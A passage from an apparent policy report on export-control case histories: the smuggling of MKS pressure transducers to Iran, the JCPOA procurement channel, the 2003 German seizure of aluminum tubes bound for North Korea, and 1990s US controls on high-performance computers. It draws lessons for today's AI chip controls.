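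British police arrested Cheng at Heathrow in February 2014, after he had reportedly flown in to watch a football match. Britain extradited him that December, and he pleaded guilty a year later, admitting to exporting 185 transducers in 2009. At his sentencing, prosecutors put the total for 2009 to 2011 at 1,185, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. The judge found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon".

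Iran probably had other suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Detained in United Kingdom for Illegally Exporting U.S. Manufactured Parts* (2014) cites published photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, with MKS transducers attached to the centrifuges. The best-known pictures of him there date from April 2008, ten months before Jamili asked Cheng for MKS gauges.

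The destination of the rest of Hu's transducers is less clear. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) links thousands of units to Iran's centrifuge program. But the Justice Department's documents on Hu mention only unauthorized buyers "in China and elsewhere", and the largest number that prosecutors traced to Iran is the 1,185 in Cheng's case.

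### An abnormal order and a false customer

Cheng's orders between April 2009 and January 2011 totaled 1,185 transducers and more than $1.8 million, or about $1,500 each and an average of about 55 a month. A large chip factory contains hundreds of machines that work under vacuum, and many need more than one gauge, so a single company could have bought all 1,185 to equip one new plant. The conspirators instead spread their orders over several names, some of which belonged to established MKS customers, so no single order needed to look large.

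Officials can compare the size of an order with what the stated buyer could use. This works for spark gaps because a hospital's needs are small and easy to estimate. For transducers, a limit low enough to catch an order of 55 a month would also catch every chip maker building a factory. A smuggler who uses a false customer can also choose one whose needs match the order. Karni also named a real hospital, but it could not have used as many spark gaps as he ordered.

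Paperwork can expose an abnormal order, but an application for a false customer can list a consistent quantity, price and use, so the official has to look for information outside it. For the licenses that belonged to real companies, someone could have asked each customer how many transducers it had received. A yearly statement sent directly to those customers from headquarters in Andover would probably have shown the discrepancy, unless they were in on the scheme. The managers of the front companies would have confirmed everything, so officials would have needed to visit the premises and look for machines that used the gauges.

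BIS could do little of this in China, where it had very few officers and had to arrange visits through the commerce ministry. One company's gauges still had few enough licensed buyers to check, unlike graphics cards. The failure in the MKS case therefore had as much to do with staff and access as with the size of the market. The failure also depended on an insider, and while a visit to a customer's factory might have exposed that person, a check of the Shanghai office's own records would not have.

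The Nuclear Suppliers Group's system for sharing license refusals would not have helped with either item. Karni never applied for the license he needed, and BIS had approved the MKS licenses, so there was no refusal to share. Members also never reported 45 to 65 percent of their refusals, according to a 2002 GAO report cited by Mother Jones.

Some of Hu's customers may have come to him to avoid the licensing process. The affidavit that Export Law Blog summarizes quotes emails in which he suggested using existing licenses for Chinese buyers who needed only a few transducers, because the export process was too cumbersome and expensive for them. Burns points out that the affidavit, with one weak exception, did not claim that BIS would have refused those buyers. Hu had reason to make his methods sound harmless, but he was writing to customers and partners, not to a court. Many of his buyers were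 plausibly ordinary companies avoiding paperwork on a gauge that cost about $1,500. If so, they made it easier to hide the sales to Iran, because false names on orders were already routine in the office. A seller of reactor pumps has little reason to avoid licensing, since an application costs little compared with the equipment. Sellers of AI servers also deal with false customers, and in one recent case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges, smugglers set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find.

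There is no evidence that a license review alerted the authorities in either case. Stewart thinks it likely that they learned of Cheng's network from intelligence agencies. The arrests also depended on luck, because Karni, Hu and Cheng had each traveled to a country where American agents could arrest them or ask for their extradition. Chinese authorities brought few export-control cases of their own. At a workshop for Chinese companies in early 2015, Stewart heard a Chinese official criticize the United States for prosecuting Chinese citizens, and the industrialists there applauded.

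### The procurement channel for Iran

On January 16, 2016, eleven days before Cheng's sentencing, the United States dropped its charges against Jamili as part of a prisoner exchange. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action took effect the same day. Under this 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Iran also gained a legal way to buy listed nuclear goods, including pressure transducers, through the agreement's procurement channel.

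An exporter's government sent a proposal for the sale to the UN Security Council, which passed it to a Procurement Working Group. The members were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and Iran, and a European Union representative coordinated the group. It had 20 working days to review the proposal, or 30 if a member asked for more time. It could recommend approval only if no member objected, although two members could refer a blocked proposal to a higher body. After a favorable recommendation, the sale could go ahead unless the Security Council voted it down within five working days. An undisputed proposal would take at most 49 days, less than the 62 days that BIS averaged in 2025.

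Iran had to provide a signed end-use statement and let the exporting country verify how it used dual-use items, with experts from the other parties if the exporter wanted them. The IAEA could visit the places where Iran used trigger-list items. Iran had consented to these checks in advance, so exporters did not have to negotiate each visit as American officers did in China.

The agreement also changed what investigators had to prove. In the MKS case they had to show who had lied to the American government and when. Under the agreement, The Diplomat explains, Iran accepted that buying such transducers outside the channel would itself be a violation. An inspector who found a new MKS gauge at Natanz could ask which approved proposal covered it, but would still have to show that it had arrived after January 2016, which is difficult if someone has removed the serial number. Stewart saw a gap in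 the arrangement because the Security Council's panel of experts on Iran, which could have investigated independently, closed on the day the agreement took effect. No government had ever reported the MKS case to the panel.

Few governments used the channel. The UN Security Council (2018) recorded 13 proposals from three countries in a half-yearly report published in mid-2018. The group recommended eight for approval, governments withdrew two, and three were still under review. The Security Council's next report recorded that one of those three was rejected and two were withdrawn, and it counted five new proposals, all from one country. The group had therefore considered 18 proposals in about a year and backed at least 12. Over its life the channel received only a few dozen proposals, whereas BIS receives tens of thousands of license applications a year.

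American policy explains much of the shortage. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and by November he had restored sanctions that could also punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran. A European firm with an approved proposal could still lose its bank or its American customers. Even before 2018, many banks were unwilling to handle payments from Iran. Proposals fell from 13 to five as the sanctions returned, which fits this explanation, though two half-years are thin evidence.

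The procedure may also have put off some exporters. Their governments had to submit details of the sale to a group that included competitors' governments, though its members promised confidentiality. The working group also wrote standard messages explaining the channel to other governments, which suggests that some did not know how to use it. Iran had been buying through middlemen for years, and nobody knows how many purchases it kept out of the channel.

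The working group kept meeting without the United States. It met five times from December 2024 to May 2025, bringing its total to 99 meetings, and had no proposals to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). Seven governments could examine each sale closely because there were so few. The channel never handled enough sales to show whether they could have done the same for a product like the transducer, which MKS alone sold to Chinese buyers by the thousand.

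On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany told the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating its commitments under the nuclear agreement. Under the resolution that endorsed the agreement, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council did not, and in late September the old ban on selling Iran most listed nuclear goods came back into force. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. They hold that the resolution and its procurement channel expired on October 18, 2025.

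## Aluminum tubes for North Korea, 2003: the catch-all control at work

Iran's procurement channel dealt with goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, but buyers for secret programs also look for goods that fall just outside them. In April 2003 a German company shipped about 22 tons of aluminum tubes that North Korea probably wanted for centrifuges. Germany needed a catch-all control to stop the shipment, because the group's dual-use list covers large aluminum tubes only if the alloy can withstand at least 460 megapascals before breaking. The 6000-series alloys that North Korea was buying usually break at a little over 300.

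### Why governments added a rule without a list

American exporters have needed a license for unlisted goods meant for nuclear weapons work since the early 1980s. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), by a Commerce Department licensing official, traces the history. Before and during the Gulf War, American officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush responded by announcing the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which extended the nuclear rule to those weapons.

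The government was also shortening its lists as the Cold War ended. It processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Nilsson describes EPCI as the counterweight to this change, because companies could sell more goods freely but had to pay attention to who was buying. By then more than 95 percent of American exports were on no list, so in principle the catch-all applied to nearly everything the country sold abroad.

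In 1987 Iraq bought part of H+H Metalform, a German maker of machines that shape thin-walled precision tubes. The company later supplied Iraq's centrifuge and missile programs, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Investigations into German export violations in the 1980s led the government to add a catch-all clause to its trade law in 1990, as Joyner (2004) recounts in *The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative*. The European Community later put a similar clause in Article 4 of its common dual-use regulation. Germany kept a separate national clause for goods meant for conventional weapons in thirteen listed countries.

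The international groups adopted catch-all controls later. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical and biological goods, agreed in 2002 on the first catch-all in any multilateral regime, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004, a year after the tubes left Hamburg, so Germany was acting under European law.

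### Knowing, suspecting and being told

The simplest trigger for a catch-all control is the seller's actual knowledge of the end use. If a customer writes that he wants the tubes for a centrifuge plant, the seller must apply for a license, even if the same tubes could go to a bicycle factory without one.

Exporters rarely receive such a letter, so the rules also cover a seller who has reason to know. The American definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true. The Commerce Department published a set of "red flags" to help companies judge. One of Nilsson's examples is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. Under European law, an exporter who is aware of a forbidden use must notify the authorities, who decide whether the sale needs a license. Each member state chooses whether to impose a similar duty on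 an exporter who only has grounds for suspicion.

The third trigger is a government notice. American exporters asked for it because they did not know which foreign buyers worried officials. The government can inform an exporter by letter or publish a buyer's name in the Federal Register so that every exporter counts as informed. The Entity List grew out of this practice in 1997.

A prosecutor needs very different evidence for each trigger. To show that a seller knew, or had reason to know, the prosecutor has to infer what the seller was thinking from emails, prices and odd requests. Showing that officials informed the seller takes a dated document, but officials can send one only if they have already found the sale.

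### The *Ville de Virgo*

The exporter was Optronic, a company in southwestern Germany run by Hans-Werner Truppel. The paperwork described the tubes as material for a Chinese aeronautics company. The German government believed the Chinese company was a front for North Korea, and Optronic's business contact was North Korean, according to a *Der Spiegel* report summarized in The Irish Times' *German held over suspect nuclear link with N Korea*.

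Dockworkers in Hamburg loaded the tubes onto a French ship, the *Ville de Virgo*, in early April 2003. *Der Spiegel* reported that the German government vetoed the shipment during loading. Truppel's lawyers later argued that the Hamburg shipping firm had received initial approval before running into trouble with the authorities. Both accounts of the timing may be accurate, because customs officers routinely clear goods that are on no control list, and the licensing authorities could have vetoed the shipment afterward. The lawyers also accused the government of entrapment. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reported that the court immediately dismissed that claim.

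Police arrested Truppel on April 9. By then the ship had left, and Germany had no power over a French vessel at sea. German intelligence alerted the French authorities, who ordered the captain to unload the containers in Egypt. He left them at Damietta, a Mediterranean port just west of the Suez Canal.

DW reported 214 tubes and *Der Spiegel* 22 tons, figures that are consistent if each tube weighed about 100 kilograms. DW called the tubes German, but OODA Loop (2003), a security news service, reported that German authorities thought they were British-made. Where the tubes were made did not affect the license requirement, because they were leaving from Germany.

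In August 2003 prosecutors charged Truppel with failing to obtain a government permit and also charged two employees of the shipping firm. The trial opened in Stuttgart on October 15. Prosecutors called the aeronautics story implausible. Truppel faced up to 15 years in prison and received a four-year sentence in May 2004, according to DW.

Experts told DW that centrifuges built with the tubes could have produced about 10 kilograms of enriched uranium in two years. A rough calculation supports this if the uranium was weapons-grade and each tube became the casing of one centrifuge. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A centrifuge of the type North Korea later showed to visitors supplies about 4 units a year, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200:

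214 centrifuges × 4 units × 2 years = 1,712 units, or about 8.6 kilograms

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. This shipment alone would not have enabled North Korea to produce that much in two years.

### Why the control worked this time

Officials could match the tubes to a specific machine. Albright (2007), a physicist who heads a research institute on nuclear proliferation, writes in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* that they fit the outer casing of a P-2-type centrifuge. The casing stands still while the rotor spins inside it, so it can be made of a weaker alloy than the list covers. Pakistan had copied the P-2 from a German design, so German specialists had a good basis for comparison. A general-purpose microchip can't be matched to a particular machine in this way, which is one reason catch-all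 rules have done less to keep ordinary chips out of Russian weapons.

*Der Spiegel* traced Optronic's contact with North Korea to Yun Ho-jin, a diplomat who had represented the country at the IAEA in Vienna. The United Nations later imposed sanctions on Yun and his company, Namchongang, according to The Wall Street Journal's *North Korean Pair Viewed as Key to Secret Arms Trade* (2011). Namchongang's entry in OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, links the company to purchases of aluminum tubes for enrichment since the late 1990s. In May 2003, German intelligence warned that North Korea was buying through companies in China and Singapore, SpaceWar reported, citing *Der Spiegel*. Around the same time, authorities acting at Washington's request stopped a German company's shipment of a metal-treatment chemical that can also be used to make the nerve agent tabun.

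Optronic was the only exporter selling these tubes, so officials could deal with it directly and block the whole transaction with one veto. If fifty distributors had stocked the tubes, officials would have had to notify all of them, and the notice would have prompted the buyer to use a different name.

The *Ville de Virgo* was a commercial ship whose owner answered to a friendly government. Four months earlier, the United States had tried to stop the *So San*, an unflagged ship from North Korea. Spanish special forces boarded it in December 2002 and found 15 Scud missiles bound for Yemen, but Washington let the shipment continue. According to Joseph's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2004), American officials said no treaty allowed them to keep the missiles, although skeptics thought Yemen's help in the coming Iraq war mattered more. The initiative, which President George W. Bush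 announced in May 2003, coordinates searches of suspect cargo but gives its members no new legal powers. In the tubes case, Optronic was already breaking German law, and France could give orders to the captain.

Even so, authorities do not always act on good information. JTA, a news agency, reported that American intelligence warned German export authorities in 2009 about planned shipments of parts for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak. The shipments went ahead in 2010 and 2011, supposedly to Turkey and Azerbaijan. A Hamburg court later sentenced four men, one of them to four years. The authorities had the same catch-all rule as in 2003, and the trade in these specialized parts was small, so the volume of goods cannot explain the failure.

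### Objections to the catch-all

Joyner, a law lecturer, doubts that the American rule meets the constitutional requirement of fair notice. He argues that the rule defines knowledge so broadly that it could cover purpose, knowledge, recklessness and even negligence, which the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, treats as separate states of mind. The rule also doesn't specify how far an exporter must investigate a customer, or whether a small firm must check as thoroughly as a multinational. Courts have struck down vague rules before, as in 1969, when a federal appeals court ruled that the University of Wisconsin could not expel students with "misconduct" as the only standard.

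The government's best reply is that courts allow it more room in foreign affairs. In 1936 the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of Curtiss-Wright for conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia in violation of an embargo whose details Congress had left to the President. In 1992 another appeals court rejected an exporter's complaint that the export rules had not given him fair notice, though it accepted that courts could hear such complaints. Joyner concludes that EPCI's constitutionality is open to considerable doubt.

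His objection is strongest when an exporter has to interpret hints about a customer. It is much weaker when the exporter has received a specific notice, and Truppel's lawyers complained about the timing of the government's decision. Regulators have also tried to reduce the uncertainty. The European Union's current dual-use regulation, for instance, aims to strengthen guidance for exporters, especially small and medium-sized companies. American officials have since written a similar knowledge test into their rules for data centers.

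The rule's vagueness matters less because prosecutors rarely use it. Joyner found only a handful of EPCI charges in about ten years, and companies settled almost every case before it reached a tribunal. Governments publish little about how many notices they send or how many licenses they refuse under a catch-all. The control may stop many sales through unpublicized letters, or officials may seldom use it. Joyner considers its effectiveness largely a matter of speculation.

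Exporters also have trouble challenging a notice that rests on secret intelligence, and intelligence about aluminum tubes was often wrong in these years. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials wrongly said that more than 100,000 tubes Iraq had tried to buy were centrifuge parts (Albright 2003). In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. Albright (2007) argues that this assessment rested heavily on tube orders. He points out that such tubes are easy to buy and that North Korea might have stored them or bought them for someone else. In *Freedom of Exporting in Germany*, the German export lawyer Hohmann discusses a dispute over cables for Iran and calls for openness, access to the courts and proof of a concrete danger.

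Whether the intelligence is good enough depends on what officials do with it. A wrongly refused license costs a company one sale, whereas Albright blames the 2002 claim for bringing down the 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production. Evidence good enough to refuse a license can be far too weak to justify ending such an agreement. The Stuttgart prosecutors also had to make their case in court, where experts from the IAEA, the German Foreign Ministry and the intelligence service were scheduled to appear.

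Governments also apply the rule unevenly. The Dutch government issued a catch-all notice in February 2009 in a case involving goods for Iran, but ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, describes Dutch enforcement as generally mild. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's system for sharing refusals can reduce this unevenness when members use it. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, reported its refusals of unlisted items as well as listed ones.

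A Russian trader also sent North Korea 150 tons of aluminum tubes, almost seven times the cargo that Germany stopped, according to Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*. When North Korea let Americans inspect the tubes in 2008 to prove they were not for enrichment, scientists found traces of enriched uranium on them.

Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, reports in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020) that purchases from around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a plant at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. Heinonen cites no evidence that North Korea had bought maraging steel, the very strong alloy that P-2 rotors need. He thinks the country probably relies increasingly on its own factories, and that weaker materials may make its centrifuges slower.

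## High-performance computers in the 1990s: checking every machine sold

German officials could stop the tubes for North Korea because they had found a single cargo and knew what machine it would fit. In November 1997 the US Congress gave the Commerce Department the much larger task of visiting every fast computer that American companies shipped to about fifty countries. Companies exported 390 of these computers in the first year, and inspectors visited 104. China bought 191 of the 390, and inspectors saw one of those.

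### Speed limits for computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. The personal computer made that impractical, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. Factories around the world were making small computers by the million, and in January 1985 Commerce lifted controls on the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT. The most powerful computers remained controlled. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan coordinated their exports of about ten top models, listed by name.

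In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a speed limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, MTOPS gave a theoretical peak that a seller could calculate from the specifications. The formula adjusted each processor's speed for the length of the numbers it handled. Where processors shared one memory, it counted every processor after the first at three quarters of its speed. A machine with 12 processors of 150 MTOPS each, for example, would score:

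150 + (11 × 0.75 × 150) = 1,387.5 MTOPS

With 36 of the same processors it would score 4,087.5.

The first limit was 195 MTOPS. When President Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise it because the company's workstations exceeded it. A year later the limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies needed no license to sell computers to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost none to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Limits for tier 3 rose five times in six years, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

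| Announced | License needed above, military buyers (MTOPS) | License needed above, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit doubled about every 15 months, and it had to rise quickly. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits a Chinese office would have needed an American license for many of them.

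The White House justified each increase by arguing that machines below the new limit had become too common to control, but its evidence was often a forecast. Johnson (2000), a GAO official, testified to the Senate in *Export Controls* that the July 1999 limits for military buyers were based on the speed of four- and eight-processor computers that manufacturers expected to sell a year later. The January 2002 increase assumed that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available. GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a server, IT World Canada reported. Although the limits may have lagged behind the industry in the early 1990s, at least one later increase got ahead of it.

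### What puts a computer beyond control

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart asked whether any speed limit could still work. They argued that controls make sense only if important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and officials can control where the machines go. A useful limit therefore has to be above the speed of computers whose spread officials can't control and below the speed the military work requires.

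In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research and design work that started at about 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defense against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to pass both starting points, reaching 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

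Controllability was treated as a matter of degree. The most obvious factor was the number of units sold, because a company could keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. Price affected the number sold, since many university and corporate departments could afford a computer that cost less than about $500,000. Size also mattered, because the biggest machines needed liquid cooling and special power supplies, while a small one could run in an ordinary room and was easy to move.

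Computers, like AI chips, are harder to track when they are sold through dealers. They also become harder to track as they age, because owners replace them after a few years and sell the old ones. The study therefore assumed that a popular model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships.

The last feature is ease of upgrade. A buyer can order a small version below the limit and add processors later. In the calculation above, going from 12 processors to 36 nearly triples the score. Vendors had relied on their service engineers to notice such changes, but by the mid-1990s customers could insert the processors themselves.

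The study's main example of an uncontrollable machine was the Silicon Graphics Challenge, a server that held up to 36 processors. One present-day comparison is a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

| Feature | Silicon Graphics Challenge, 1995 | Eight-chip H200 server, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Units installed | Several thousand | Hundreds of thousands, counting H100 servers |
| Price | A few hundred thousand dollars or less for a small version | Over $200,000 for the chips alone |
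| Size | A cabinet that needs no special room | About 130 kilograms, in a standard rack |
| Sales channel | A large network of third parties | Mostly server makers and their resellers |
| Upgrade by the user | Easy, up to 36 processors | Sold full; users link several servers |
| Age | Resale market within two or three years | First shipped in 2024; active resale market |

The number sold makes the H200 server harder to control than the Challenge. The 4 million chips of the H100's generation that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 would fill half a million eight-chip servers. By the study's two-year rule, the H200 became uncontrollable in 2026. Upgrades are less of a problem, because every H200 is above the American threshold by itself and no buyer can start with a small, unrestricted version. Some newer AI systems should also be easier to track, such as Nvidia's rack-scale machines,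 which join 72 chips in a liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a ton.

The study's criteria are weak because it never set a measurable point at which a machine counts as uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its claims that the computers were available worldwide and that governments and companies had too few resources to control them. Some of the study's own findings also count against its conclusion. Silicon Graphics and Cray, which made its two leading examples, were confident they still knew where nearly all their machines were, although they could not know how many processors each one now contained.

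### Sixteen computers at a Russian weapons laboratory

Under the 1996 rules, companies could sell a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country without a license if they decided the buyer was civilian. After the United States had refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the license rules. They went to the laboratory formerly known as Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The United States wanted the machines back, but after two years of negotiation Russia instead moved them to a new commercial computing center in the same town.

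In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a weapons research institute in Changsha run by the Chinese army. The computer came back to the United States.

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a tier 3 country, whether or not the sale had needed a license. The law set no deadline for these verifications.

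GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) suggests that the notices worked fairly well. In about 13 months, exporters sent 938 notices, and the agencies objected to 101. Commerce later approved 16 of these sales, denied six, and returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which also blocked the sales. Many of the objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies that the arms control agency believed had close ties to the military. Nine involved customers that had already bought fast computers without a license, so the notices helped the agencies find some buyers that exporters had missed.

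Some exporters also avoided them by dropping their applications and shipping computers that ran just under 2,000 MTOPS instead. Commerce had no system for tracking applications that exporters resubmitted after it had returned them, and relied on its licensing officers to remember or on exporters to mention the earlier submission.

### One visit in China

The record on visits was much worse. Commerce completed 27 percent of those required for the first year's exports. Outside China, it completed 52 percent, covering 103 of 199 machines.

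| Country | Computers exported | Visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| All others | 55 | 20 |

Before June 1998 China allowed no such visits, citing sovereignty, and 105 of its computers had arrived by then. That month Commerce reached an arrangement with China's trade ministry. Under the terms listed in Johnson's testimony, American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would do the checking, and American diplomats could attend only if China invited them. China decided whether and when each visit took place, and would not allow one more than six months after the computer arrived.

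Another 82 computers reached China after the arrangement without the Chinese end-user certificate it relied on. This was largely an American failure, because Commerce did not publish a rule requiring exporters to obtain the certificate until January 1999, seven months after the arrangement, and the rule applied only to shipments from mid-February. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see the machines already in China.

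Commerce also told GAO that it had to divert agents from investigations to make the visits, and that visiting every machine would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. When GAO asked for evidence, Commerce could not name any other check it had dropped to make time for the visits, and it had no analysis of when visiting every machine would become impossible.

The 1999 audit allows a rough estimate of the staff needed to check every computer. In fiscal 1998 Commerce sent teams, usually of two agents, on five trips of two or three weeks to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India. Inspectors completed 85 visits in those four countries, or 17 per trip. At that rate, the 286 remaining computers would have taken 17 more trips, or about two years' work for one agent. Embassy staff made some of the visits, so the teams' real rate was lower. Even if the teams made only half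 of them, four or five more agents could have visited every computer, provided China had let them in. At 390 machines a year, the number of computers was not yet the main obstacle.

US law required agents to visit computers sold to countries including China, India and Russia if they exceeded 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), a fixed threshold, while computers kept improving. If the threshold had stayed there, agents in 2004 would have had to visit practically every new desktop computer sold to those three countries. Congress partly solved this in October 1999 by letting the visit threshold rise along with the threshold for export notices. The backlog still reached about 700 inspections by January 2002. A Commerce official testified that it included computers no longer advanced enough to control, and that Chinese authorities had refused access to some that were still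 advanced enough.

### What an inspector could find out

Commerce told its inspectors to record a computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it. They also had to ask whether anyone used it remotely and, if so, who and for what purpose. Security around the machine that seemed too strict for an ordinary business was a warning sign.

These checks could show that a computer was in the right building, but not what it was used for. All 104 completed visits in the first year were favorable, though in another case, still open when GAO reported, a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military customer. Even a computer found at a university could have been used for missile calculations, and Energy Department officials told GAO that users can easily hide what a computer is doing. Finding out would require experts to analyze its internal data, which would be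 costly and intrusive.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) covers visits for all types of dual-use goods. Between fiscal 2000 and 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for what the audit calls countries of concern, and completed post-shipment verifications for 428 of them, or about 6 percent. Inspectors rated 82 percent of these checks favorable. Nearly every license carried conditions, such as a ban on military use or on connecting a machine to a wide-area network, and the agencies had often approved the sale because of those conditions. But only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the conditions. More than a third of the companies GAO visited or spoke to said American officials had never asked about compliance.

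Three quarters of the officials who carried out the checks said they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics and telecommunications, which were the subject of 89 percent of the checks. After an unfavorable result, a company could expect closer scrutiny the next time but could still get a license. GAO recommended better training, checks on license conditions, and written notice of those conditions to the user. Commerce generally agreed.

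### Clusters and a game console

By 2000 a buyer who wanted a powerful computer no longer had to import one. An engineer could use free software and ordinary network equipment to link many small computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. An Indian computing center on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

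The controls also put few restrictions on computer parts. Companies could ship processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) had already pointed out in *High-Performance Computing*, a paper for a joint meeting of the American and Russian academies of sciences, that a smuggler could pack tens or hundreds of such chips in a suitcase. They considered custom-made parts easier to control, since companies make fewer of them and buyers can't easily find substitutes.

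The fastest computers still mattered after clusters became available. According to the 1995 study, ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer in both capacity and delay. Clusters did well on jobs that divide into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on problems like weather prediction, in which processors constantly exchange results. Engineers at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. The controls may therefore still have delayed some weapons programs, but MTOPS did not indicate which ones.

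Japan extended the approach furthest into consumer goods. In April 2000 its trade ministry restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2, on the grounds that the game console processed images fast enough to help guide a missile. Sony had sold nearly a million of them in Japan within days of the launch that March. The ministry could require Sony to seek permission for large shipments, but Japanese shops were selling the console to anyone for about 40,000 yen, or less than $400. By autumn Sony was selling it in the United States and Europe. The console fails nearly all of the 1995 criteria, as do the gaming graphics cards that now exceed American chip thresholds.

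### Too many machines or too few inspectors

Some people conclude from this history that controlling commodity computing is futile. The best evidence for this view is that buyers could have built clusters of comparable power from parts that needed no license, even if Commerce had visited all 390 computers and found each in its proper place. President Clinton had reached a similar view by January 2001, when he said he favored ending the controls because no meaningful standard remained. He kept them only because the law required it.

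The other lesson is that the policy failed because thresholds and staffing did not keep up. Staffing is a good explanation for 1998, when a few more agents could have covered the visits outside China. Thresholds are a less convincing explanation, because after 1996 the license limits rose at least as fast as ordinary computers improved. The threshold for visits did lag, but Congress corrected it within two years. Neither lesson explains the problem in China, where the government refused access and more agents could not have made the visits.

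The futility argument is weaker for AI chips. In the 1990s anyone could buy a suitable processor in a computer shop, but BIS now controls the chips that engineers use to build a cluster. A Chinese company that links a thousand H200s has to obtain a thousand controlled chips, almost all of which are designed by one company and made by another. It can still build with Huawei's chips or with chips below the threshold, but these are slower or scarcer.

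Inspectors, though, would now have far more machines to check. If only a tenth of the half million servers built from H100-generation chips had gone to countries where BIS wanted a visit, checking each at the 1998 pace of 17 per trip would take about 2,900 trips. But thousands of AI servers often sit in one data center, whereas the computers of 1998 were scattered among separate buyers. Commerce could therefore visit every large site instead of every machine, although it already struggles to make the checks it now plans. These visits would miss servers that smugglers had moved elsewhere and could not show who was renting the rest.

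## Common microchips in Russian weapons since 2022

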